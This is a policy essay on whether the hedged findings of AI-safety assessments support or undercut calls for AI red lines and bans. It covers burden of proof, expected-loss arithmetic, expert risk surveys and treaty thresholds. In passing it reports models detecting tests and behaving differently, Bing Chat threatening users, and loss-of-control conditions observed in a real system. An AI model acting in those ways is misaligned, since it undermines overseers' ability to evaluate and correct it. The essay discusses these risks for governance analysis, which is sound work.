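Officials know that a campaign group wants to win an argument, so they discount what it tells them. A simple calculation shows why they might discount a scientific panel less. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous. If a campaign group would warn about it whether or not it was dangerous, the official learns nothing from the warning and should stay at 10 percent. Now suppose a panel would issue a warning in 80 percent of cases where the danger is real and in 20 percent of cases where it isn't. After a warning from this panel, the official's estimate should rise to about 31 percent:

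(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The numbers are invented, but the principle applies generally. A warning is informative only if its source would sometimes have stayed silent, and hedges are one of the few ways an outsider can tell whether that is so. Hedges stop being useful for this if experts add "could" to every sentence out of habit.

In the UN Panel's July 2026 report, the members list questions on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI makes it easier for private groups to cause a pandemic. They found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. An official who sees that they did not exaggerate the danger of pandemics has more reason to believe them when they write, without hedging, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI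 are lacking.

A report also helps a campaign more if the people behind it disagree in public. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, included Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who all later signed the superintelligence statement. Another adviser was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Advisers do not have to endorse the text, so this shows only that sceptics had a chance to object to it, which most campaign documents cannot show.

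Officials who promote the reports sometimes make stronger claims for them. In a comment on the UN website, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the realities described in the July report "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Verified" is a strong word for a review of other people's research, and Gill was talking about AI's unequal benefits, not loss of control.

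Campaigners can share in the experts' credibility only if they quote the experts' hedges too. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opens with "Experts agree". The organisation then predicts what the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build itself, "will rapidly create". It published this in November, two months after the UN Panel declined to estimate the probability of severe loss of control. An official who read both would probably trust the campaigners less. Whether most readers reward caution is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments on trust.

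### Waiting is also a decision

Governments face the evidence dilemma of whether to act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. They have no neutral option, because companies keep building and releasing systems while a government waits, just as they would if it had decided to permit them. According to UN News (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he presented the July report.

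The dilemma is easy to restate in a way that favours delay. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a plain-language guide by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says policymakers need reliable scientific data "before introducing regulations". The Panel wrote only that they need evidence to make informed decisions, and that applies to a decision to leave AI unregulated too.

The UN Panel gives several reasons to doubt that waiting a year would lead to a better decision about AI, even if evidence usually improves with time. Companies hold much of the relevant information and design most of the safety tests. AI models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and they now score almost perfectly on many of them. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. A more capable system could therefore be harder to assess than the one before it, and a government that waited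 for clear evidence might end up with less of it.

Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Governments can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but nobody can take back a model's weights once a company publishes them, and the Panel notes that people can modify such models for malicious purposes. This difference favours caution about any step that is hard to reverse, even when the danger is no more likely than not.

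Others have treated a lack of understanding as a reason to slow AI down, though an engineer could equally treat it as a reason to do more research. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and other experts issued the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. At the press conference, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz called AI "a technology we do not understand", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Later that month, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

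The Panel itself draws a milder conclusion. Its members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and point to tests that are harder to memorise, research on what happens inside models, and monitoring of systems after release. A government could also require companies to report incidents, which would produce evidence without banning anything. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against doing nothing until the science is settled, but to justify a prohibition, campaigners need a further premise about who bears the burden of proof.

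### The burden of proof

The UN Panel's sentence that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions is of little use to a government that has to prove danger before it can act. It is much more useful under a rule that makes developers prove safety. The two rules give different results in only one situation:

| State of the evidence | Government must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
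|---|---|---|
| The system is dangerous | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Nobody can tell | Allowed | Prohibited |
| The system is safe | Allowed | Allowed |

A hedged finding usually describes the middle row, so whether it helps or hurts a campaign for prohibition depends largely on which rule the audience already accepts.

People who want AI developers to bear the burden of proving safety usually compare AI with products whose developers already bear it. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres said, "We do not let medicine reach a child until it is proven safe", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. At the launch of the Global Call, Russell said that the nuclear industry had held off building power stations until it "had some idea how to stop them from exploding", according to *The Verge*'s *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*. He argued that AI companies should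 likewise not build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) until they know how to make it safe.

American state legislators made a similar argument after the summer's incidents, which did not depend on showing that any particular model would go rogue. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) says that if researchers "cannot reliably prevent their models from going rogue", much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk.

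These comparisons rely on the precautionary principle, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Governments adopted the weaker form at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't shift the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, goes further and places the burden on whoever proposes an activity. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, have called precaution "paramount" for AI without choosing between the two forms, but a campaign for prohibition needs something close to the stronger one.

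Developers can fairly ask what would count as proof. Regulators require trials showing that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a given use, because no company could guarantee that a medicine is harmless. The absence of a scientific guarantee does not show that AI would fail a comparable test, because nobody has yet agreed what the test should be. But the UN Panel observes that AI lacks the rigorous independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, and that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

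### Bans that last until someone shows safety

A conditional prohibition makes the burden of proof a rule by banning something until someone meets a stated standard of safety. A red line in the strict sense would prohibit it in all circumstances, but the same organisations campaign for both.

The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban: a "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety reported on it in its newsletter. Russell, who signed, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant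 chance of causing human extinction. He denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense".

Another signatory, the former White House adviser Jon Wolfsthal, put the burden of proof on developers and their funders. Unless they know that such a technology cannot escape human control, he said, "it must not be unleashed". Bengio wanted scientists to determine how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, which would make it possible to end the ban.

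The scientific condition applies only to lifting the ban, so disagreement among experts like that described in the AI Safety Report would keep the ban in place. The report would not have to recommend anything for campaigners to make this argument, and they could quote both sides in full.

It is much less clear how the ban would end. The signatories do not define "broad", and a small group of determined sceptics might prevent a consensus for decades. Scientists also cannot test a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build, so they would have to reason from theory and weaker systems. Even a perfect proof of safety would not be enough without public support. In the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans thought developers should wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and controllable. Anthropic identified the same gap when it discussed a possible pause in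 June 2026. Dawn reported the company's view that a meaningful pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it.

A later statement goes further towards answering these questions. On 24 September 2026, three days after the UN Panel's brief, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* urged governments to "limit" recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Two of the three organisations behind it, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, also run the Global Call. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed.

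The paper observes that AI companies already warn about the dangers of recursive self-improvement, but set, measure and judge their own limits. It asks governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders can verify. An independent authority would require developers to demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems they use only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and would be free to publish the results. Companies would report serious incidents quickly, and governments would prepare ways of shutting systems down.

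"Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", since companies could keep working below the threshold. But an authority with auditors could decide whether a system meets the standard, which a worldwide scientific community can't easily do. The dispute is about who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, since companies already accept the basic form of the rule. In a post about its launch, the Global Call for AI Red Lines quoted a passage in OpenAI's safety framework about models with critical cyberattack capabilities, which begins "Until we have specified safeguards".

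A third campaign, Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the superintelligence demand in its declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* and adds that highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" need review and independent oversight before development. Under this rule, a hedged assessment would be enough to start a review, though the reviewers might then approve the system.

Surprisingly, the September statement does not mention the UN Panel's brief. It instead cites more than a decade of warnings from researchers that AI could escape human control, a weaker source than 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly who had just examined a real incident. The statement may have been finished before the brief came out.

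### How uncertainty can raise the expected loss

A mathematical argument supports the claim that doubt is a reason for more caution. Suppose the loss from an AI failure grows as the square of its severity, so that a failure of severity 2 costs 4 and one of severity 3 costs 9. If experts are certain that the severity will be 2, the expected loss is 4. If they think that 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average severity is still 2, but the expected loss is higher:

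(1² + 3²) / 2 = (1 + 9) / 2 = 5

The bad surprise adds 5 to the loss, while the good surprise reduces it by only 3. If the range widens to an even chance of 0 or 4, the average severity remains 2, but the expected loss rises to 8. When the loss is the square of the severity, uncertainty always raises the expected loss by the variance of the severity, a standard measure of how widely the possibilities are spread.

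The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues made this argument about climate change in *Scientific Uncertainty and Climate Change* (2014). If damage accelerates as the planet warms, greater uncertainty about the amount of warming raises the expected damage, so the uncertainty that some people cite as a reason to delay is a reason to act.

The argument works only if losses grow faster than severity. If they grew in direct proportion, an even chance of severity 1 or 3 would produce the same expected loss as a certain severity of 2. If they grew more slowly, as the square root of severity, uncertainty would slightly reduce the expected loss, from 1.41 to 1.37. Climate researchers can estimate damage from past heatwaves and floods, but nobody has measured how losses from AI grow with severity. Those losses might accelerate if a local failure spread across organisations and borders, as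 the UN Panel warns it could, or if humans lost the ability to correct a large failure. But they could not accelerate indefinitely, because they cannot exceed total loss.

The example also keeps the average severity fixed. Many hedges about AI do not, and they often include the possibility that nothing goes wrong. If an expert who was certain of severity 2 comes to think that 0 and 2 are equally likely, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2. If the equally likely outcomes are instead 0 and 3, the average severity falls from 2 to 1.5, but the expected loss rises from 4 to 4.5. Doubt about AI therefore strengthens the case for caution only when it includes severe enough outcomes.

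### When a ban is worth its cost

To decide on a ban, a government also has to know what it would give up. Suppose a ban certainly costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The expected benefit is *p* × L, so the ban is worthwhile when *p* × L is greater than C, or

*p* > C / L

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the ban, the ban is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. The table gives the net benefit for a wide range of probabilities, in multiples of the ban's cost.

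| Probability of the loss | Loss is 10 times the cost | Loss is 100 times the cost | Loss is 1,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.99 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.9 | 0 | +9 |
| 5% | −0.5 | +4 | +49 |
| 20% | +1 | +19 | +199 |
| 50% | +4 | +49 | +499 |

In the middle column, a ban is justified if the danger is above 1 percent, so someone who puts it at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should both support the ban. A campaigner therefore doesn't need experts to agree on a number, as long as nearly all of their estimates are above the threshold. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

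An opinion writer in Common Dreams uses a version of this reasoning, asking how the benefits of AI can be worth "the one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". At one in six, a perfectly effective ban is worthwhile if doom would do more than six times as much harm as the ban. The figure is only an average of opinions, but if doom would do 100 times as much harm, the ban would still be worthwhile at a probability 16 times lower.

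No real ban would be perfectly effective. If one removed only a quarter of the danger, the threshold in the middle column would rise from 1 to 4 percent. The UN Panel gave no probability for severe loss of control, so its brief alone cannot show whether the risk exceeds any threshold. A campaigner who cites it has to take an estimate from another source or argue that even a low one would justify a ban.

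### Uncertain costs and rival dangers

The cost of a ban is also uncertain, and opponents can use the same hedges to make it look large. Campaigners who take uncertainty about AI's dangers seriously therefore have to consider uncertainty about its benefits too. The UN Panel reports estimates that AI will add less than 1 percent to overall productivity over ten years, and others that it will raise economic output by 5 to 7 percent over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. If a ban cost ten times what its supporters assumed, the 1 percent threshold would rise to 10 percent.

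This objection is much stronger against some bans than others. Banning AI systems from copying themselves without permission would probably sacrifice little, since few useful products depend on self-copying. A prohibition on superintelligence might sacrifice enormous benefits, although a conditional one would mainly delay them. The Panel's members raised a similar concern about a different ban, writing that barring minors from all access to generative AI would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. Advocates quoted by CIVICUS Lens reply that limits can help innovation by increasing public trust, which is plausible for narrow limits but less so for broad ones.

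A country also loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too, since stopping alone may leave it behind. Bengio made this point to Transformer, saying that an agreement is in countries' rational interest: "You want the other guy to follow some rules".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a deeper problem with the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Most decisions carry risks on every side, so a strong version of the principle can forbid both a technology and a ban on it. AI companies have an argument of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), they hope that more powerful models will find ways to make later models safe. If so, a ban could delay the safety research that its supporters are waiting for. Nobody can guarantee that a ban is safe, either. OpenAI's Pachocki recently made the case for using stronger AI to make AI safer, but also called racing towards recursive self-improvement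 risky.

Supporters of a ban can answer that losing control of an AI system is harder to reverse than holding back safety research. Governments can end a pause if it is holding back that research, or exempt the research from the start. They may have no way to bring an escaped system back under control. This answer is good for short pauses but weakens as they get longer, because deaths from diseases that AI could have helped cure are also irreversible.

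The formula C / L has an odder consequence when the loss is enormous. If extinction counts as a trillion times worse than the cost of a ban, any probability of extinction above one in a trillion justifies the ban, so anyone with a frightening enough story could demand a ban on almost anything. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger promises someone an astronomically large reward in exchange for their wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but multiplies the tiny probability by the huge reward and hands over the wallet.

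Campaigners can avoid the problem by arguing only from dangers supported by evidence. Loss of control is one such danger, because the UN Panel found in its brief that the three conditions long linked to it had already occurred together in a real system. But the finding does not establish whether the probability of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent or 20 percent. Because a ban on superintelligence would have large downsides, that probability could decide whether the ban is worthwhile.

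## The case that hedged findings weaken calls for prohibition

A legal ban has to state what violates it. Expert assessments of AI mostly report differences of degree, such as a model helping novices more than last year's model did or finding more software flaws, and the evidence may be thin. Opponents of AI red lines argue that such findings cannot show where a ban should begin. They also treat the uncertainty in the reports as a reason to wait.

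### Six red lines and the findings on them

The table compares six of the ten examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ with what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the AI Safety Report in February and what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July. Neither group offers a measurable threshold that would let a government tell when a system had crossed any of the six lines.

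| Proposed ban | AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 | Undefined in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions | No section on it | Outside the mandate | Which decisions are critical |
| Deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | One model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures; effect on real risk uncertain | AI lowers the expertise needed; extent of the risk poorly understood | How much help is too much |
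| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | One AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software; no reports of an attack by AI alone from start to finish | New models found flaws that had survived for up to 27 years | How capable an agent may be |
| AI that copies or significantly improves itself without authorisation | Models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves | No finding on copying; AI agents beat human researchers at AI research tasks of up to two hours | How much improvement is significant |
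| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No section on it | AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations | How many people make surveillance "mass" |
| AI that poses as a human | People took AI text for human writing 77% of the time, and cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time | 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within about a year | What counts as disclosure |

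The UN Panel can't fill the gap on nuclear command because its mandate is non-military. Its members think the mandate also excludes military chemical and biological risks. They can therefore assess whether AI helps a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army do so. By the same reasoning, they could study cyberattacks by criminals and surveillance by police, but probably not cyberattacks or surveillance by armed forces.

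The AI Safety Report's findings on cyberattack have aged fastest, because they predate the breach at Hugging Face.

Some of these bans have little need for a capability threshold. A government doesn't have to measure how capable an AI system is before forbidding anyone to give it launch authority, or before requiring a chatbot to tell users that it is an AI. These rules still have unclear cases. For example, software that filters radar warnings before an officer sees them could influence a launch decision without having authority over it. But courts regularly deal with vague words in laws. The bans on weapons help, cyberattack and self-replication are harder to write because they depend on what a system can do, and ability increases gradually.

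### How much help is too much

Even a library helps people build weapons a little, so a ban on AI systems that "facilitate" weapons development has to specify how much help counts. Researchers measure that help in uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. If 5 of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 8 of 100 complete it with the internet and an AI model, the model has raised the success rate by 60 percent, or three percentage points. The study can establish both figures but cannot show whether they are too high.

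Real uplift studies are much less clear than this invented one. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A later study found that models without their safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, partly because a realistic study might break national security laws or the weapons conventions. Bengio and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the danger.

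The FAQ's line on cyberattack is more specific. Among other things, it covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". That depends on the defenders' speed as well as the AI's, so the same system could be lawful one year and banned the next because software companies had become slower at patching. An example from the UN Panel shows how hard this would be to judge. In April 2026, after Mozilla began using advanced models to look for security bugs in its Firefox browser, it fixed 423 of them, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker with the same models could have found the same bugs.

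Bengio and colleagues wrote that it remains difficult to assess when a model becomes likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory. Even if governments agreed on that point, it would be hard to tell when a model had passed it, because capabilities may interact in ways that nobody understands well. Outsiders have reportedly built software around some models that drew out more hacking ability than pre-release tests had measured. A model could therefore pass its test and later cross the line without any change to the model itself. This uncertainty matters for a treaty because laboratory experiments suggest that groups cooperate less well when they don't know where danger begins.

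AI companies set their own thresholds, but these are a poor basis for a treaty. OpenAI rates a model's capabilities "High" if they could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" if they could introduce unprecedented new ones. Both definitions are qualitative, and other companies use different categories. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the companies' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, and the UN Panel points out that no one outside the companies verifies their thresholds.

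Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that posed by existing models and other technology. This standard allows total risk to rise gradually. If each new model raises the risk by 10 percent over the last, no single release looks alarming, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A fixed red line would stop this, which is a good argument for having one, but somebody would have to decide where to set it, and the assessments don't help with that decision.

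### How disagreement reads to a policymaker

The assessments give officials a record of disagreement rather than a probability. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous". They do not say how many experts find it plausible, so readers cannot tell whether experts are evenly split or nearly all on one side. The UN Panel's September brief gave no estimate for severe loss of control either. A finance ministry that compares AI safety with flood defences therefore has a probability for the flood but none for loss of control. Busy officials may well treat the missing estimate as zero, though the Panel's members did not.

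Surveys can supply a probability, but the numbers vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in the autumn of 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI venues and made up about 15 percent of the researchers contacted. The survey asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI.

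The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes that project.

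| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (Karger and colleagues) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
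| 11 sceptics (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 worried participants (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |

The first two rows are a reason to be careful with these figures. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot logically be higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high. The choice of average also matters. The median answer to the first question was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The opinion writer in Common Dreams probably got "one in six" for the average researcher from that mean.

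The spread also weakens the argument that experts need not agree on a number as long as nearly all of their estimates justify a ban. If a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as a ban, the ban is justified when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 percent. The AI experts' median in the tournament is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it, so whether a ban is justified depends on which group an official trusts. The argument holds if a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm, because the threshold falls to 0.1 percent and even the sceptics' median is slightly above that.

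The 22 participants in the last study debated for weeks and finished almost as far apart as they had started. Much of their dispute was about timing, since they disagreed much less about the distant future. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was about 30 percent and the worried group's was about 40 percent.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Even so, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This result is more useful to campaigners than any of the probabilities, although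 concern about a danger is much weaker than support for a ban.

Better evidence about AI's abilities would not necessarily lead experts to agree, either. The UN Panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters predicted AI's effect on productivity. Most of their disagreement remained even when they all assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb the technology.

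All the probabilities in the table date from 2023 or earlier, before nearly all current AI systems existed. Researchers who have since read about the Hugging Face incident might answer differently, so campaigners or opponents who quote these surveys as current opinion overstate what they show.

### The argument for waiting

The best-known political use of this uncertainty was against California's SB 1047, a milder measure than a red line. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against mass casualties and other catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and several similar statements. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to Newsom that there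 was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of rules until people understood the marginal risks of AI compared with existing computer systems.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor raised a deeper objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that estimating the probability of danger from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. Insurers, by contrast, can price fire cover because many houses have burned down. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the survey figures are guesses rather than rough measurements of risk, and a government can't get a meaningful expected loss by multiplying them by the size of the loss.

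An early rule can also be wrong. Several governments decide which AI models to regulate by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute longer while it answers, and the thresholds don't count this extra computing. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective. A treaty that had set such a threshold in 2023 would already need revision.

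A ban can harm the people it is meant to protect. Defenders find software flaws with the same AI abilities that attackers use, so a broad ban on those abilities would have prevented many of Mozilla's repairs. Similarly, in biology, an AI tool that predicts how a pathogen behaves can also help researchers develop a treatment.

Governments can legally lift a ban that proves unnecessary, as supporters of red lines point out, but international bans can last for decades after the evidence has changed. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs placed cannabis in its strictest category, with heroin. A UN commission removed it from that category only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, and the treaty still restricts it. A country that wanted to leave an AI treaty early would also have to persuade others, and the officials and companies that had adapted to the ban might defend it.

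This case is reasonable, and strongest against bans on broad abilities with many good uses. It is much weaker against a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, because it's hard to name a benefit the world would lose. The demand for evidence is also not always sincere. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, called rules on AI discrimination a "solution in search of a problem" because, he said, there had been no massive evidence of it. Yet discrimination is one of the better documented harms of AI, and the UN Panel reports that the evidence is growing. If opponents reject even these rules for lack of evidence, campaigners can fairly ask what evidence would be enough.

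### How a high standard of evidence can backfire

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to setting the standard so high that governments never require the disclosures and tests that would produce that evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Other researchers could therefore learn little from an early and fairly harmless case of an AI system behaving badly.

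Existing evidence is skewed toward what is easy to measure, so researchers find openly offensive statements by a language model more readily than subtle bias in its choice of words. The evidence also comes mainly from what has already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues argue that those successes helped engineers disregard safety warnings. A government that waited for a comparable AI disaster would have excellent evidence, but too late to prevent that disaster.

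Industry also pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues compare the situation to tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where companies called for more research to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues, and one from Fred Singer's 1990 argument against climate action. The three sound alike, but people can use the same words for good and bad causes, and the evidence that smoking kills was far stronger in 1965 than the evidence of catastrophic danger from AI was in 2024. The comparison is a reason to check who is asking for more research, but it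 doesn't settle whether they are right.

The most important part of the paper for red lines is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that poor understanding of AI is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules cost little and improve understanding. They accept that poor understanding can also be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules.

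A red line is a substantive rule, so campaigners who cite the paper against people who want to wait are citing authors who partly agree with those people about bans. Casper and colleagues instead defend 15 goals for regulation that would help governments identify and study risks. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all had plenty of room to adopt more such policies.

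### Policy that produces evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Stanford AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. An international prohibition is about as committal as policy can be. Casper and colleagues criticised the article's four milestones for future work as too vague to use, and pointed out that five of its authors had industry ties that it did not disclose.

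A year later, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), published in *Science* by Bommasani and a partly different group of 19 co-authors, argued that policy should also help generate evidence. It called on governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Its co-authors include Narayanan and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Global Call, so the position appeals to people who disagree about red lines.

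*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a review that Newsom commissioned after his veto, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is limited. It also defines evidence broadly. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so the report counts any systematic analysis that takes account of emerging research and the wider context. Under that definition, a hedged assessment is a reasonable basis for a decision, so campaigners face a lower standard than Newsom's words in 2024 suggested.

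The two sides now want many of the same things from governments, and they work together. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were all members of the writing group for the 2026 AI Safety Report. They still disagree about how long governments can safely spend collecting evidence before they ban anything. Disclosure rules and incident reports would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous system in the meantime. A campaigner could accept the middle position and ask governments to agree now on which findings would trigger a ban, but that would require the threshold that the assessments don't provide.

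Public health panels use the GRADE Evidence to Decision framework, cited in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), to turn medical research into recommendations. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence, then considers benefits, harms, costs and feasibility before deciding how strongly to recommend something. Because certainty and strength are separate judgements, GRADE's guidance allows a panel to make a strong recommendation on weak evidence in a few situations, including when the possible harm is catastrophic. No body has the mandate to do this for AI, since the two standing assessments review the evidence but don't make recommendations.

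### Setting a limit by political decision

Governments often set a fixed limit even when scientists find that a risk rises gradually. By a common rule of thumb in road safety, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, so a 10 percent increase in speed leads to about 46 percent more of them (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). The risk does not jump at 50 kilometres an hour. Many countries chose that limit for towns because drivers and police needed a number, and some cities have since chosen 30. Supporters of red lines can argue that a treaty could likewise limit how much an AI system may help with weapons or how far it may improve itself. Under such a treaty, governments would decide how much danger to accept, using scientists' descriptions of how it rises.

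Countries have already made political commitments on two of the six lines without a scientific threshold. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither commitment is a binding treaty, and both concern uses of AI, which are easier to define than abilities.

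A nuclear treaty is a closer parallel for abilities. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. A test of 151 kilotons would have been no more dangerous than one of 149, but the limit was clear. Compliance was difficult to check because seismologists could estimate the size of a distant explosion only to within about a factor of two. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely violations that many seismologists doubted. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to check. They had also accepted early on that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

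An AI treaty would have the same difficulty, because AI developers have no equivalent of a speedometer for dangerous ability. Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, and Casper and colleagues defend its use as a threshold, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Testing a model's abilities would measure the danger more directly, but models may detect that they are being tested.

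Whichever measure governments chose, they would probably have to change the number later, and a treaty can make that easier. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, member countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each ratifying an amendment. Governments adopted the protocol in 1987 with modest cuts, while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. They strengthened it repeatedly as the evidence improved.

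## Whether the reports can serve as neutral evidence

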